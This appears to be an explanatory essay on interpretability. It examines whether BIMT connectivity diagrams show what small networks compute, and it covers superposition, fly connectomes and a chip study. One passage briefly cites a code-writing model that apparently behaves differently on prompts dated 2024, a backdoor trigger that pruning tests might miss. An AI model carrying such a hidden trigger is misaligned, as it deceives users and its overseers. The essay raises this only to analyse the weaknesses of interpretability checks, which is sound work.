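Liu and colleagues had reason to expect the number nine. If the four objects are the corners of a tetrahedron, each permutation corresponds to a rotation or reflection. Each of these movements can be described by a matrix, here a table of numbers with three rows and three columns, and multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for one movement followed by the other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda had argued that networks learn such tasks through matrices of this kind. Each matrix has nine entries, and Liu and colleagues describe the match as exact.

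Liu and colleagues' appendix shows that the neurons don't hold the nine matrix entries. If they held the entries, or weighted sums of them, some linear transformation would turn the true matrices into the learned values. The researchers searched for the best such transformation from 100 random starting points, and every search left 56% of the learned values' total squared size unexplained. A perfect match would leave 0%.

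Neuron 22 alone is enough to rule out a match, because it is +1 for every even permutation (one that takes an even number of swaps) and −1 for every odd one, and no weighted sum of the nine entries produces that pattern. Each of the other eight neurons is close to +1 or −1 for some permutations and 0 for the rest. To see which, Liu and colleagues drew the 24 permutations as points on a graph, joined them by arrows for two basic moves, and marked where each neuron was active. Several neurons had the same pattern, shifted or rotated. The researchers conclude that most of the neurons correspond to subgroups or cosets, which are families of permutations such as "all those that put object 4 in first place". They conjecture that the network combines several matrix codes into one with fewer non-zero values than any of them.

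Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, found a similar code in ordinary networks trained on permutations of five and six objects. Almost every neuron they examined took only a few distinct values, one for each coset. They also worked out how a network uses sign neurons. In their example, an even first permutation adds 1 to the neuron's input and an odd one subtracts 1, while an even second permutation subtracts 1 and an odd one adds 1. The contributions cancel if the permutations are both even or both odd, and the neuron fires only if the first is even and the second odd. The network needs another neuron for the opposite case, and every network they trained had at least two sign neurons.

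Stander and colleagues copied the set-up of Chughtai and colleagues for these two groups but reached a different conclusion about what the network does. Finding out why took them a lot of effort, and they warn that it is very hard to be confident of an interpretation even in such a simple setting. The BIMT neurons for four objects look more like the cosets Stander and colleagues found than like a single matrix, although the networks differ in size and training.

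The diagram helped here because BIMT left only nine neurons to examine. Stander and colleagues remark that even their one-layer network was too large to visualise all at once, and they found the pattern by looking closely at the activity of single neurons. But the diagram's only clue to what the nine neurons meant was their number, which suggested the wrong code.

### A slope and some handwritten digits

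The seventh task uses a small transformer. Each input is a short sequence with an example x₁, its answer y₁ = w × x₁, and a new number x. The network must output w × x. The slope w differs from sequence to sequence, so the network has to work it out from the example each time instead of storing it in its weights.

Liu and colleagues drew only the last of the network's two blocks. The drawing clearly shows which neurons in that block are active, but it leaves out the block's attention, which moves information between positions in a sequence. The slope depends on the example, and the answer comes out at the position of the new number, so the information has to move between positions somewhere. A reader can't tell from the drawing how it moved, only where it may have ended up.

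Recordings showed that several active neurons correlated with the slope, but none determined it alone. Pairs of neurons (8 with 9, and 11 with 19) encoded it jointly and nonlinearly, so reading off the slope requires knowing both neurons' values and where that pair of values falls on a curved map. This relationship isn't apparent from seeing the two neurons side by side in a diagram.

In a second version, the example x₁ could be close to zero. The exact answer, (y₁/x₁) × x, requires dividing by x₁, and the network predicted badly when x₁ was small. Liu and colleagues plotted the slope against two neurons that correlated with it and found four regions with abrupt changes at the borders. They take these changes as further evidence of the division problem, but nothing in the diagram indicates that the network fails for small x₁.

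The last task is MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The diagrams clearly show that during training the network dropped its connections to pixels at the edge of the image, which are always blank. They also show that the swaps placed the outputs for 1 and 7 next to each other, probably because the two digits look alike.

The middle of the network is less clear. Liu and colleagues ranked the first layer's features by the total size of their weights and found 38 strong ones. They describe these as more than edge detectors, similar to the intermediate or high-level features of networks built for images, but don't say what any of them responds to or how removing it would affect the network's answers. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) later tested BIMT networks with automated circuit discovery.

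They also noticed that most weights in the middle layer were negative and most in the last layer positive, which suggested to them that the middle layer works by "pattern mismatching", where the absence of certain strokes counts in favour of a digit. However, the paper contradicts itself on this observation. The main text describes the middle layer's weights as mostly negative, while the caption of the figure meant to confirm this describes them as mostly positive. Pattern mismatching is only a guess without a test that removes some of these weights and checks the predictions.

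### What the simpler drawings cost

The costs mentioned earlier come from the first version of the paper, which only compared networks with and without BIMT. For the version published in December 2023, Liu and colleagues averaged five runs for each method and added networks trained with the L1 penalty alone:

| Task | Measure | No penalty | L1 penalty | BIMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent formulas | loss | 0.0052 | 0.0079 | 0.0074 |
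| Shared squares | loss | 0.000011 | 0.000012 | 0.000080 |
| Distance formula | loss | 0.00012 | 0.00018 | 0.0013 |
| Slope from an example | loss | 0.000078 | 0.000072 | 0.00018 |
| Handwritten digits | accuracy | 98.5% | 98.4% | 98.2% |

Every method got 100 per cent on the other three tasks. The difference on the digits is about as large as the variation between runs, so BIMT may barely reduce accuracy there. On the shared squares and the distance formula, its loss is about seven times L1's. L1 also removes most connections, so sparsity alone probably doesn't explain the higher loss, unless the two penalties differed in overall strength.

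The same version reports the modularity score Q, which Clune and colleagues had used for their evolved networks. BIMT had the highest Q on every task, but its advantage over L1 varied. On the distance formula, Q was 0.33 with L1 and 0.39 with BIMT, so L1 gave most of the modularity with a small part of the loss in accuracy. On the permutations, Q rose from 0.37 with L1 to 0.63 with BIMT, and accuracy stayed at 100 per cent.

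### Drawings that change with the starting point

Liu and colleagues also tested how much the diagram for modular addition depends on chance. They added noise, with a standard deviation as small as 0.000001, to a fixed set of random starting weights. Even with the smallest noise, the connections from the second hidden layer to the output differed considerably, although the trees were mostly in the same places. They conjecture that training passes many branching points, where a tiny difference can lead to another solution. Entirely different starting weights changed the pattern of modules more, but the networks still formed trees, and in many places three neurons of the first hidden layer fed one neuron of the second.

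Liu and colleagues list this sensitivity as a limitation of the method. They suggest that the global structure may be enough for interpretation, and they want a theory of which networks count as equivalent, so that researchers can tell superficial changes from fundamental ones. Until such a theory exists, the practical remedy is to train several networks and rely only on what they share.

The features that recur when training is rerun are mostly easy to see in a diagram, such as how the network divides into groups. For the formula tasks, the diagram also showed which inputs reached which output, and that was enough to learn something true about the task. In every case, including the easy ones, finding out what a neuron represented required recording activations, removing parts of the network or writing out formulas. This work was necessary even when the diagram agreed with the theory, as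 it did for the permutation network, where only the attempt to fit the matrices showed that the neurons represented something else.

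## How much of a computation does a connectivity diagram show?

A reader could count nine active neurons in the drawing of the permutation network and still guess the wrong code. A more complete drawing would prevent some of these mistakes, because the diagrams leave out numbers that affect the network's answers. But even a reader who knew every weight and bias exactly could make others, because they would still have to work out what the network computes with them.

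### What the drawings leave out

Liu and colleagues scale line widths separately in each layer, so the thickest line in every layer has the same width, whatever its weight. If the largest weight is 4 in one layer and 0.5 in the next, a line at half the full width represents a weight of 2 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second. Doubling all the weights in a layer would usually change the network's answers, but it wouldn't change the drawing.

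Their description of the drawings mentions only weights, so the biases are missing too. This can matter a lot. The formula for the two-moons classifier has three biases (1.43, −0.17 and −2.07). At the point (0, 0), it gives a score of about 7.7, which corresponds to a probability of 99.96 per cent for one of the crescents. If the three biases were set to zero, the drawing would look the same, but the score would be exactly 0 and each crescent would get a probability of 50 per cent.

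The thin lines are a different problem, since they are in the drawing but nobody can see them. Suppose a neuron has one incoming weight of 1.0 and 400 of 0.01. If the thick line is 2 millimetres wide, each thin one is a fiftieth of a millimetre wide, and the neuron appears to have a single input. Suppose also that all its inputs have size 1. The thick line then contributes 1.0, and the contribution of the thin ones depends on their signs:

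- If all 400 push in the same direction, they add up to 4.0, four times as much as the visible line.
- If 240 push up and 160 push down, they add up to 0.8.
- If the signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.2 (0.01 times the square root of 400).

The formula networks are too small for this to happen on that scale, but each neuron in the digit network's first hidden layer has 784 incoming weights, one per pixel.

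There is some reason to expect the harmless case, because Liu and colleagues trained with steps of roughly 0.001. Weights that the task doesn't use should therefore stay within a few thousandths of zero, with no consistent sign, and four hundred of them would typically add up to a few hundredths.

The L1 penalty is the same for 400 weights of 0.01 as for one weight of 4, so it doesn't favour lines that people can see. If 400 neurons carry the same signal, the network can pass it on through 400 lines too faint to see instead of one thick one. A distance penalty is larger for the 400 faint lines than for one thick line from the nearest neuron, because most of the 400 neurons are further away. This may partly explain why Liu and colleagues could delete more parameters from networks they had trained with the distance penalty.

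### Deleting the lines nobody can see

An engineer can check whether the thin lines matter by setting every weight below some threshold to zero and measuring the loss again. If the loss barely changes, the network didn't need those weights. Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on the problem with outputs x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₄ − x₂x₃. They deleted weights and biases from the smallest up and, in their appendix, plotted the test loss against the number that remained. The networks trained with a distance penalty did best.

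The curve is good evidence that BIMT networks are easy to prune, but weaker evidence that their drawings are complete. Liu and colleagues applied one threshold to the whole network, while a reader looking at the drawing effectively applies a different one in each layer. A weight of 0.1 might be the thickest line in one layer and invisible in another. The surviving parameters also include biases, which aren't in the drawing. In discussing the curve, Liu and colleagues only rank the training methods and don't give the loss that remains when the network keeps just the lines a reader can make out. The removal test on the modular-addition network comes much closer to measuring this, and that network kept its full accuracy with only the three visible trees.

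A stricter check would delete, in each layer, every weight whose line is too thin for a reader to see (say, less than a twentieth as thick as the thickest line) and compare the network's answers before and after on each input. If the thin weights matter for only one input in a thousand, the average loss may hardly move. The test inputs must also include the cases in question. An engineer who pruned the code-writing model that Barez and colleagues describe, and tested it only on prompts dated 2023, would not learn whether the deleted weights affected its behaviour on prompts dated 2024.

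The check matters more for larger networks, because the number of thin lines grows much faster than the number of neurons. Liu and colleagues accept that drawing the connections is useful only for small networks.

### What a complete drawing would leave open

Very small networks show how little the pattern of lines can determine. Take a network with two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and call their sum s. Two hidden ReLU neurons each receive both inputs with a weight of 1, and the output combines the two neurons. Small changes to the numbers give three different functions:

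OR = ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1)

XOR = ReLU(s) − 2 × ReLU(s − 1)

AND = ReLU(s − 1) − ReLU(s − 2)

| Inputs that are on | OR | XOR | AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 |

OR is on when at least one input is on, XOR when exactly one is, and AND when both are. If a burglar alarm with two sensors used XOR instead of OR, it would stay silent when both sensors went off.

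All three networks have the same six lines, five blue and one red. The OR and AND networks have identical weights and differ only in their biases, so a drawing of the weights looks the same for both. The XOR network differs from the OR network in a single weight, which is −2 instead of −1. Under Liu and colleagues' drawing rule, the red line for this weight already has the full width in the OR network and can't get thicker, so the blue line beside it becomes half as thick instead. A reader comparing the two drawings would conclude that the wrong weight had changed.

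Anyone who knows the small network's parameters could work out what it computes by calculating its output for all four combinations of inputs. A larger network has too many possible inputs to try them all, so researchers look for a short description of what it does, such as "it adds the angles", and test whether the description fits. More than one description may fit their evidence.

### One task, several algorithms

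For example, Zhong and colleagues compared two small transformers that both did modular addition perfectly. Both also placed the numbers on nearly perfect circles, scoring about 99.8 per cent on a measure of circularity. Yet they used the two different methods described earlier. One, a standard transformer, used the clock method, while the other, whose attention the researchers had fixed to treat every position in the sequence alike, used the pizza method.

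To tell them apart, Zhong and colleagues had to look at the scores the networks gave to each answer. A clock network should give the right answer the same score for every pair of numbers. In a pizza network, the score for a ring with frequency k is multiplied by this factor:

|cos(πk(a − b)/59)|

For k = 1, the factor is 1 when the two numbers are equal and only about 0.03 for 0 and 29, which are almost opposite each other on the ring. Zhong and colleagues therefore measured how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference, compared with all pairs. The result is close to 0 if the difference determines the score and close to 1 if the difference is irrelevant. It was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network.

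They also calculated how the score changes when either embedding moves slightly. The pizza method first averages the two points, so moving either one has the same effect. The clock method multiplies their coordinates, so the effect of moving one point depends on where the other is. The two effects were 99 per cent similar in the pizza network and 33 per cent similar in the clock network.

This comparison is limited as evidence about diagrams because the two networks had different attention, which a diagram of the whole architecture could show. Zhong and colleagues also trained many networks with attention strengths throughout the range between the two extremes, and most of those with circular embeddings fell clearly into one group or the other. The boundary was fairly sharp, and wider networks needed stronger attention before they switched to the clock. Only about a third of the one-layer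 transformers and about 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers had circular embeddings. Some of the others placed the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the analysis of those networks for later.

### One network, many explanations

Zhong and colleagues found different algorithms in different networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked how many explanations fit a single network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which made it small enough for a computer to test every possible circuit, meaning a subset of the network's neurons and connections. They found 85 circuits that still gave every right answer after everything else was removed.

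Next, they tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. The XOR network above shows what makes a reading valid. Its first hidden neuron has an activity of 0 when no input is on, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are on. Reading it as OR means treating 0 as "off" and both 1 and 2 as "on". If the second hidden neuron is AND, the output is "OR but not AND", which is right. Reading the first neuron as AND means treating both 0 and 1 as "off". Both hidden neurons would then be off when no input is on and also when one input is on, but the network's output differs between these cases, so this reading fails. Méloux and colleagues still found an average of 536 valid readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

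They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for it inside the network. Many equivalent algorithms compute XOR. For example, "at least one input is on, but not both" gives the same answers as "the first is on without the second, or the second without the first". To test whether a group of neurons played its supposed role in an algorithm, the researchers copied the group's activity from a run on one input into a run on another and checked whether the output changed as it should under that algorithm. They tried only two algorithms by hand. Both passed perfectly, with 159 different ways of matching them to parts of the network, so even this demanding test did not narrow the explanations down to one.

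The problem got worse in larger networks. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. These counts are, if anything, too low, because the researchers skipped circuits that used most of the network. They also trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers, the only part they examined.

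A wiring-length penalty should reduce the number of circuits, since many exist only because the network has spare parts and several subsets can perform the task. Training a network on several tasks at once, which probably leaves fewer parts idle, reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks. A penalty that removes spare connections should have a similar effect. In the BIMT network for two moons, deleting any one of the remaining weights caused mistakes, so the only circuit is probably the whole network. Méloux and colleagues didn't test networks trained in this way. But their results on the smallest networks suggest that pruning wouldn't settle what each neuron stands for, since even networks with two neurons per hidden layer could typically be interpreted in dozens of ways. They also found that preferring the simplest or sparsest explanation didn't single one out.

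Computational legibility doesn't require a unique explanation, and Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that an explanation only has to be good enough for prediction and control. Having several explanations becomes a problem when they predict the same answers on every input that someone has tried but different answers on others, like the two accounts of the agent that might be seeking doors or red things. XOR has only four inputs, and all the surviving explanations predict the network's answers equally well, but in a large network nearly all possible inputs are untried. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are toys and that the problem might disappear at scale, but they think anyone who expects this should show why.

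### From wiring to activity in a fly

Neuroscientists have argued about similar questions for years because they have complete wiring diagrams, called connectomes, of some small nervous systems. A connectome shows which neurons connect and how many synapses (contact points) they share, but not how quickly each neuron responds or how strong a single synapse is.

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, tested how well wiring can predict neural activity. They modelled the part of the fruit fly's brain that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They took the connections from microscope data, and worked out whether each one excites or inhibits mostly from data on the cells' signalling chemicals and receptors. By assuming that neurons of the same type behave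 alike, they reduced the unknown quantities to 734. They trained the model to judge motion in video clips, without using recordings from real flies, and adjusted only those 734 numbers and a separate network that translated the activity into an answer.

Earlier experiments had established for 32 cell types whether the cell responds more to light getting brighter or dimmer. The researchers trained 50 versions of the model, and the median prediction of the best ten was right for all 32 types. These versions also correctly predicted which cells first respond to motion in a particular direction.

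Lappalainen and colleagues then tested which information the model needed. With the right wiring but random values for the 734 unknowns, it still predicted the preference for brighter or dimmer light well, but it did poorly on direction, which also required training on the task. After training, the model needed only the signs of the connections to get the light preference right. To predict how strongly the motion detectors prefer one direction, it needed to know which individual neurons were connected. To predict which direction they prefer, it needed the synapse counts as well. Signs, connections and synapse counts correspond roughly to the colours, pattern and thickness of the lines in a connectivity diagram.

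Models with the same wiring and almost the same task performance can still differ in what a given cell does. The cell type T4c responds to upward motion in real flies. In the 50 trained models, it responded to upward motion in one group, to downward motion in another and to no particular direction in a third. The average task error was 5.297 for the first group, 5.316 for the second and 5.357 for the third, a spread of about 1 per cent. Two types of neuron that feed T4c also had opposite preferences for brighter and dimmer light in the upward and downward groups. If researchers measure T4c's preferred direction and keep only the models that match, those models also have the correct light preferences for the two input types.

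Looking at a small part of the diagram would also have misled a reader. A cell needs lopsided input from several neighbouring points in the visual field to detect direction, and 19 cell types have it. The models predicted that only 12 of them are selective for motion, so if the models are right, this wiring pattern is not enough for a cell to detect direction.

Lappalainen and colleagues suspected that sparse wiring leaves fewer ways to do a task, and tested this on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They copied each network's connections without their strengths, trained the copy on the same task and compared the activity of matching neurons. The typical correlation was 0.85 when the networks had 10 per cent of the possible connections, and 0.38 when they had 80 per cent. If the copy also started with rough estimates of the strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 however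 dense the network was. A sparse diagram therefore constrains the activity more than a dense one, which is encouraging for anyone who trains networks with few connections. Knowing the approximate connection strengths helps even more.

The fly model leaves out a lot, including electrical synapses and the chemicals that change how neurons respond, and it covers only one function of this part of the brain. It also got the response of at least one cell type wrong. Theory suggests that some of the ambiguity would arise in other networks too. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, trained a "student" network to reproduce the activity of a "teacher" that had the same connections but different neuron and synapse properties. They found that the connections are often not enough to determine the activity, even in networks that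 do a specific task. According to a summary of a seminar on this work, published by World Wide (2024), recordings from a small subset of the neurons can remove the ambiguity, and the theory can help researchers choose which neurons to record.

People can also infer function directly from a connectome, without training a model. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) used the fly's wiring to predict that six cell types help it see shapes by responding to the orientation of edges. He presents this as a prediction for experiments to test, which seems the right way to treat a function inferred from a diagram.

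### A chip with nothing left to measure

An engineer who studies an artificial network has much more information than a fly researcher. The engineer knows every weight, bias and activation function, can record every neuron on any input, and can predict the activity by running the network. Understanding the network is still difficult. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) examines a system where understanding was the only difficulty.

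Jonas and Kording studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected. Since a transistor's behaviour is well understood, the wiring was enough to simulate the chip perfectly, and the simulation could run the start of the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Jonas and Kording then treated the simulation as if it were a brain and applied the usual methods of neuroscience.

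An algorithm that sorts transistors by their connections found several types. Some stored information from one clock tick to the next, and others controlled the arithmetic unit. These groups have some meaning, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and Jonas and Kording say the result is far from an understanding of how the processor works.

Next, they removed the transistors one at a time and checked whether each of the three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered for some games but not others. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needed still does a small part of a basic operation, such as adding two digits, so calling it a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be misleading. Recording activity could be just as misleading. The activity of a few transistors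 varied strongly with the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, although they had no direct role in setting it.

An engineer would want a different explanation. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves numbers between small stores called registers or sends them to the arithmetic unit. Each of these parts contains many transistors, and engineers know what it will output for any input. Jonas and Kording could judge the methods only because people had designed the chip and could describe it this way. The methods didn't produce this description, even with a complete wiring diagram and unlimited recordings.

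"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" acknowledges that a chip isn't a brain, and a chip isn't a BIMT network either. The paper suggests that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation instead of starting a game. The small networks in the BIMT experiments come close to that condition, since each does one narrow task.

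## Can a sparse, local network still hold superposed features?

A sparse, local network can still hold superposed features, because a few strong connections per neuron are enough to pack more features into a layer than it has neurons. How many more depends on how far the connections can reach and which features share a neuron. Deleting weak connections from the wiring diagram removes one place where complexity can be hidden, but it doesn't rule out superposition. The worked examples below were built by hand, not trained, and their arithmetic is not taken from a published paper.

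### Fifty-seven features on nineteen neurons

Suppose a hidden layer has 19 neurons, numbered 0 to 18, and there are 57 features, each either present or absent. Each feature has its own input, which connects to three hidden neurons, and a present feature adds 1 to the activity of each of them. The sets of three neurons come from {0, 1, 6}, {0, 2, 10} and {0, 3, 7}. Shifting each of these by 0 to 18 positions, with neuron 0 following neuron 18, gives 19 sets, so there are 57 in total, one per feature.

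A Steiner triple system is a collection of three-neuron sets in which every pair of neurons belongs to exactly one set. If each feature has its own set, two features share at most one neuron.

To read a feature, an output neuron adds up the activity of the feature's three neurons and compares the sum with a threshold of 2.5. A feature that is present alone has a sum of 3. Suppose {0, 1, 6} and {0, 2, 10} are both present. Neuron 0 has an activity of 2, neurons 1, 2, 6 and 10 have an activity of 1, and both features have a sum of 4. The absent feature {1, 2, 7} has a sum of 2. No absent feature can have a higher sum, because it shares at most one neuron with each of the two present features. The threshold therefore gives the right answer for all 57 features whenever at most two are present.

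Thresholding can fail when three features are present. If {7, 8, 13} is present with the other two, the absent feature {1, 2, 7} has a sum of 3, the same as {7, 8, 13}, so no threshold can separate them. This matters less when features are rarer. If each is present independently in 1 per cent of inputs, three or more occur together in about 2 per cent of inputs.

With one feature per neuron, the layer would hold 19 features. The code holds three times as many, using 171 of the 1,083 possible connections between inputs and hidden neurons, or 16 per cent. All 171 lines in the diagram would be equally thick, so there would be no faint ones to prune. Yet each neuron serves nine features. If a researcher found that neuron 0 responds to one of them and removed the neuron, the network would also fail to detect the other eight, because each would have a sum of only 2 when it appeared alone.

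This network is sparse but not local, and its diagram doesn't fall into separate groups, since every neuron shares a feature with every other neuron.

### Shorter connections leave less room

Suppose a strong distance penalty splits the layer into separate blocks of n neurons, and each feature must fit inside one block. Each feature uses three pairs of neurons, and no two features can share a pair. A block has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so it holds at most n(n − 1)/6 features, or (n − 1)/6 per neuron.

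| Neurons in a block | Features it holds | Features per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 57 | 3 |
| 9 | 12 | 1.33 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 |

With seven neurons, the code is no better than giving each feature its own neuron, and with fewer it is worse.

The limit is less strict than it looks in the table. If each neighbourhood partly overlaps the next, instead of forming a separate block, the same counting allows up to twice as many features for the same reach. The restriction to two present features also applies to each block separately, so a layer with many blocks can handle many present features at once if they are spread across blocks. And if no block ever has more than one feature present, each feature needs only two neurons, which it can share with other features, so seven neurons can hold 21 features, one for each pair. A small visible group can therefore still hold superposed features, but only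 if those features rarely occur together.

Swapping neurons, as BIMT does, can't make the 19-neuron code local. Suppose the layer has BIMT's width of 2, and each input sits directly below the middle one of its three neurons, which is the best possible place. The sideways length of a feature's wiring is then the distance between its two outer neurons, which is half the sum of the three distances between its neurons. Because the code uses every pair of neurons exactly once, the sideways total for all features is half the sum of the distances between all pairs, or about 63, whatever the order of the neurons. The average connection runs 0.37 sideways, compared with 0.15 if the features sit in blocks of seven neighbouring neurons with the same spacing.

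In a seRNN, whose input connections are free, the limit doesn't stop a unit from receiving any mixture of task variables.

### Two features on one line

The triple code also has a higher L1 penalty. Each feature needs three incoming and three outgoing weights of size 1 for the threshold to separate a present feature from an absent one and give an output of 1, so its penalty is 6. A feature with its own neuron needs one weight of 1 on each side, for a penalty of 2. BIMT doesn't penalise the number of neurons, so it favours one neuron per feature over the triple code if a layer has enough neurons.

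Another kind of sharing is possible however local the network is, because it uses only one hidden neuron. As in the earlier example of "in French" and "mentions a dog", one feature makes the neuron's activity positive, the other makes it negative, and two ReLU outputs each keep one sign. The hidden neuron has to be linear, meaning it passes on the sum of its inputs unchanged, because a ReLU neuron can't transmit a negative number. This also assumes that the two features never occur together.

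Whether a penalty favours this arrangement depends on where the features come from. Doubling the weights into a linear neuron and halving the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged, so arrangements should be compared using the scaling that gives each one its lowest penalty.

If each feature has its own single input, the split between incoming and outgoing weights that minimizes the L1 penalty gives every weight a size of 1. A shared neuron has two incoming and two outgoing weights, for a penalty of 4. Two separate neurons have one incoming and one outgoing weight each, so their total penalty is also 4. Adding distance to the penalty breaks the tie. With a row spacing of 0.5, two straight vertical routes have a penalty of 4 × 0.5 = 2. If the second feature's input and output sit 0.2 to the side of the first's, and the shared neuron is directly above the first input, the shared route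 has a penalty of 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.7 = 2.4.

The result is different when both features depend on the same inputs. Imagine eight thermometers that each report how far the temperature is above or below normal. One output has to give the total if it is above normal, and the other has to give it if it is below. With one shared hidden neuron and incoming weights of size a, the outgoing weights must have size 1/a, and the penalty is

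8a + 2/a

This penalty is lowest at a = 0.5, where it equals 8. With two hidden neurons, each has its own eight incoming weights and a penalty of 8a + 1/a. That penalty is lowest at a ≈ 0.35, where it equals 5.66, so the total for both neurons is 11.3. Sharing a neuron gives a lower penalty because the second feature reuses the eight incoming weights the first already needs.

| | One shared neuron | Two neurons |
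|---|---|---|
| Separate inputs, L1 penalty | 4 | 4 |
| Separate inputs, wiring-length penalty | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Same eight inputs, L1 penalty | 8 | 11.3 |
| Same eight inputs, wiring-length penalty | 6.4 | 8.3 |

For the last row, the eight inputs are evenly spread over a layer of width 2, and the two outputs sit 0.2 apart in the middle. Accounting for distance reduces the saving from 29 to 23 per cent. Sharing still has a lower penalty at least as long as each output's sideways distance from the shared neuron is less than the distance between layers.

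A wiring-length penalty therefore discourages features with distant, separate inputs from sharing a neuron, but it encourages opposed features with the same inputs to share one. So when a BIMT diagram shows a network split into separate strands, one unit is unlikely to serve two of them. But features within a strand draw on the same inputs, so a unit there may well have two roles.

### Sharing without a shortage of neurons

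Training doesn't always find the arrangement with the lowest penalty. Shi and colleagues summarise work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which features ended up sharing neurons even though the models had enough dimensions for every feature to have its own. At the random start of training, one neuron can happen to be the best placed for several features, and noise or a penalty that encourages sparsity can preserve that arrangement. The L1 part of the BIMT penalty encourages sparsity.

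A rough calculation shows that features could easily share a neuron by chance. If each of 57 features were assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons, about 1.6 pairs would share a neuron on average. In about half of these pairs, the features would have opposite signs, and ReLU outputs could tell them apart if they rarely occurred together.

A distance penalty may not undo such an accident, even where sharing a neuron incurs a larger penalty than using separate ones. In the example with separate inputs, the second feature's route through the shared neuron has a penalty of 1.4, while a route through an unused neuron directly above its input would have a penalty of 1.0. But gradient descent meets the same kind of barrier as with crossed wiring. By the time the new route carries 4 per cent of the signal, the total penalty has risen from 1.4 to 1.57. BIMT's swaps don't help this time, because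 a swap never splits one neuron's features between two neurons.

A polysemantic unit in a sparse diagram is therefore weak evidence that the network was short of neurons, because its polysemanticity could just as well be left over from random initialization.

### Computing new features with shared neurons

In the examples so far, the features only pass through the hidden layer. Computation in superposition means computing more new features than there are neurons. Shi and colleagues describe a small network, trained by Elhage and colleagues, that learned to output the absolute value of each input with fewer hidden neurons than inputs. An input could wrongly excite an unrelated output. Another neuron then inhibited that output, and the output's ReLU removed the negative remainder. In a connectivity diagram, the inhibitory connection would look like part of the output's calculation, although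 it only cancels an error.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general method. The task is to report, for every pair among m yes-or-no features, whether both are present. The obvious network has one neuron per pair, computing ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which takes 499,500 neurons for a thousand features. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two features in its subset are present.

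The firing of one such neuron doesn't show which pair of features caused it. But when features 1 and 2 are both present, all the neurons whose subsets include both features fire. If features 2 and 3 are present instead, only the few neurons in this group that also connect to feature 3 fire, so the average over the group stays near zero. The average therefore shows whether features 1 and 2 are both present, provided that only a few features are present at a time.

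The wiring in this construction is sparse. With d neurons and m features, each input weight is non-zero with probability log²m/√d. If the network has just enough neurons to keep the error to at most ε, the fraction of non-zero weights is roughly ε/log²m, which shrinks as the number of features grows. For a million features and an error of 0.1, only about 0.025 per cent of the connections would exist, assuming base-2 logarithms and setting the constants omitted from the proof to 1.

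Under the same assumptions, the result is far from applying at practical sizes. The number of neurons grows with log⁸m/ε², and Shi and colleagues calculate that log⁸m is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features. Dividing by ε² = 0.01 gives 2.5 × 10¹², which is five times the number of pairs, so using one neuron per pair would take fewer neurons. Sharing neurons is certain to help only when the number of features is very large. Hänni and colleagues also point out that their features are all yes-or-no and rare, and that it is unclear how many features in real networks are like this.

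### When the inputs are in superposition too

The sparse construction requires each input feature to have its own neuron. In a deep network, a layer often receives features that the previous layer has packed into shared neurons. Hänni and colleagues handle this case by multiplying the sparse weights by a matrix that reads each feature off those neurons, but their method doesn't guarantee that the product is sparse.

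The layer with 57 features shows why. Suppose a second layer of 19 neurons has to hold the same features, with each feature moved to a different set of three neurons. A middle row of 57 threshold neurons, one per feature, would keep the wiring sparse, with 171 connections on each side, but that row would not be in superposition. Without it, the weight from a neuron in the first layer to one in the second has to be the number of features that use both. For a random rearrangement, about 81 per cent of the 361 possible connections are then non-zero. The example illustrates only the density of the wiring, because with so few neurons, leakage between features would make the signal unreadable.

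Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, make this approach work with larger layers. Their network computes any chosen list of m′ pairwise ANDs, with inputs and outputs both in superposition, using on the order of √m′ × log m′ neurons. In the main case, each output gets its own random set of neurons, and both of its inputs feed that set. Each neuron in the set adds the two inputs and applies a bias of −1, which gives 1 if both are present and 0 if only one is. Further steps remove the noise from overlapping sets. Adler and Shavit report that their later study with Dan Alistarh found the same technique in small networks trained by gradient descent.

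They build the network from sparse tables that link features to neurons, but it runs on products of these tables, which link neurons to neurons. They model each entry of a product as proportional to the number of events that occur out of r, each with probability 1/r. That number is zero about 37 per cent of the time, so about 63 per cent of the connections are non-zero. A connectivity diagram of the network would therefore be dense, even though a diagram of its features and their logic would be sparse.

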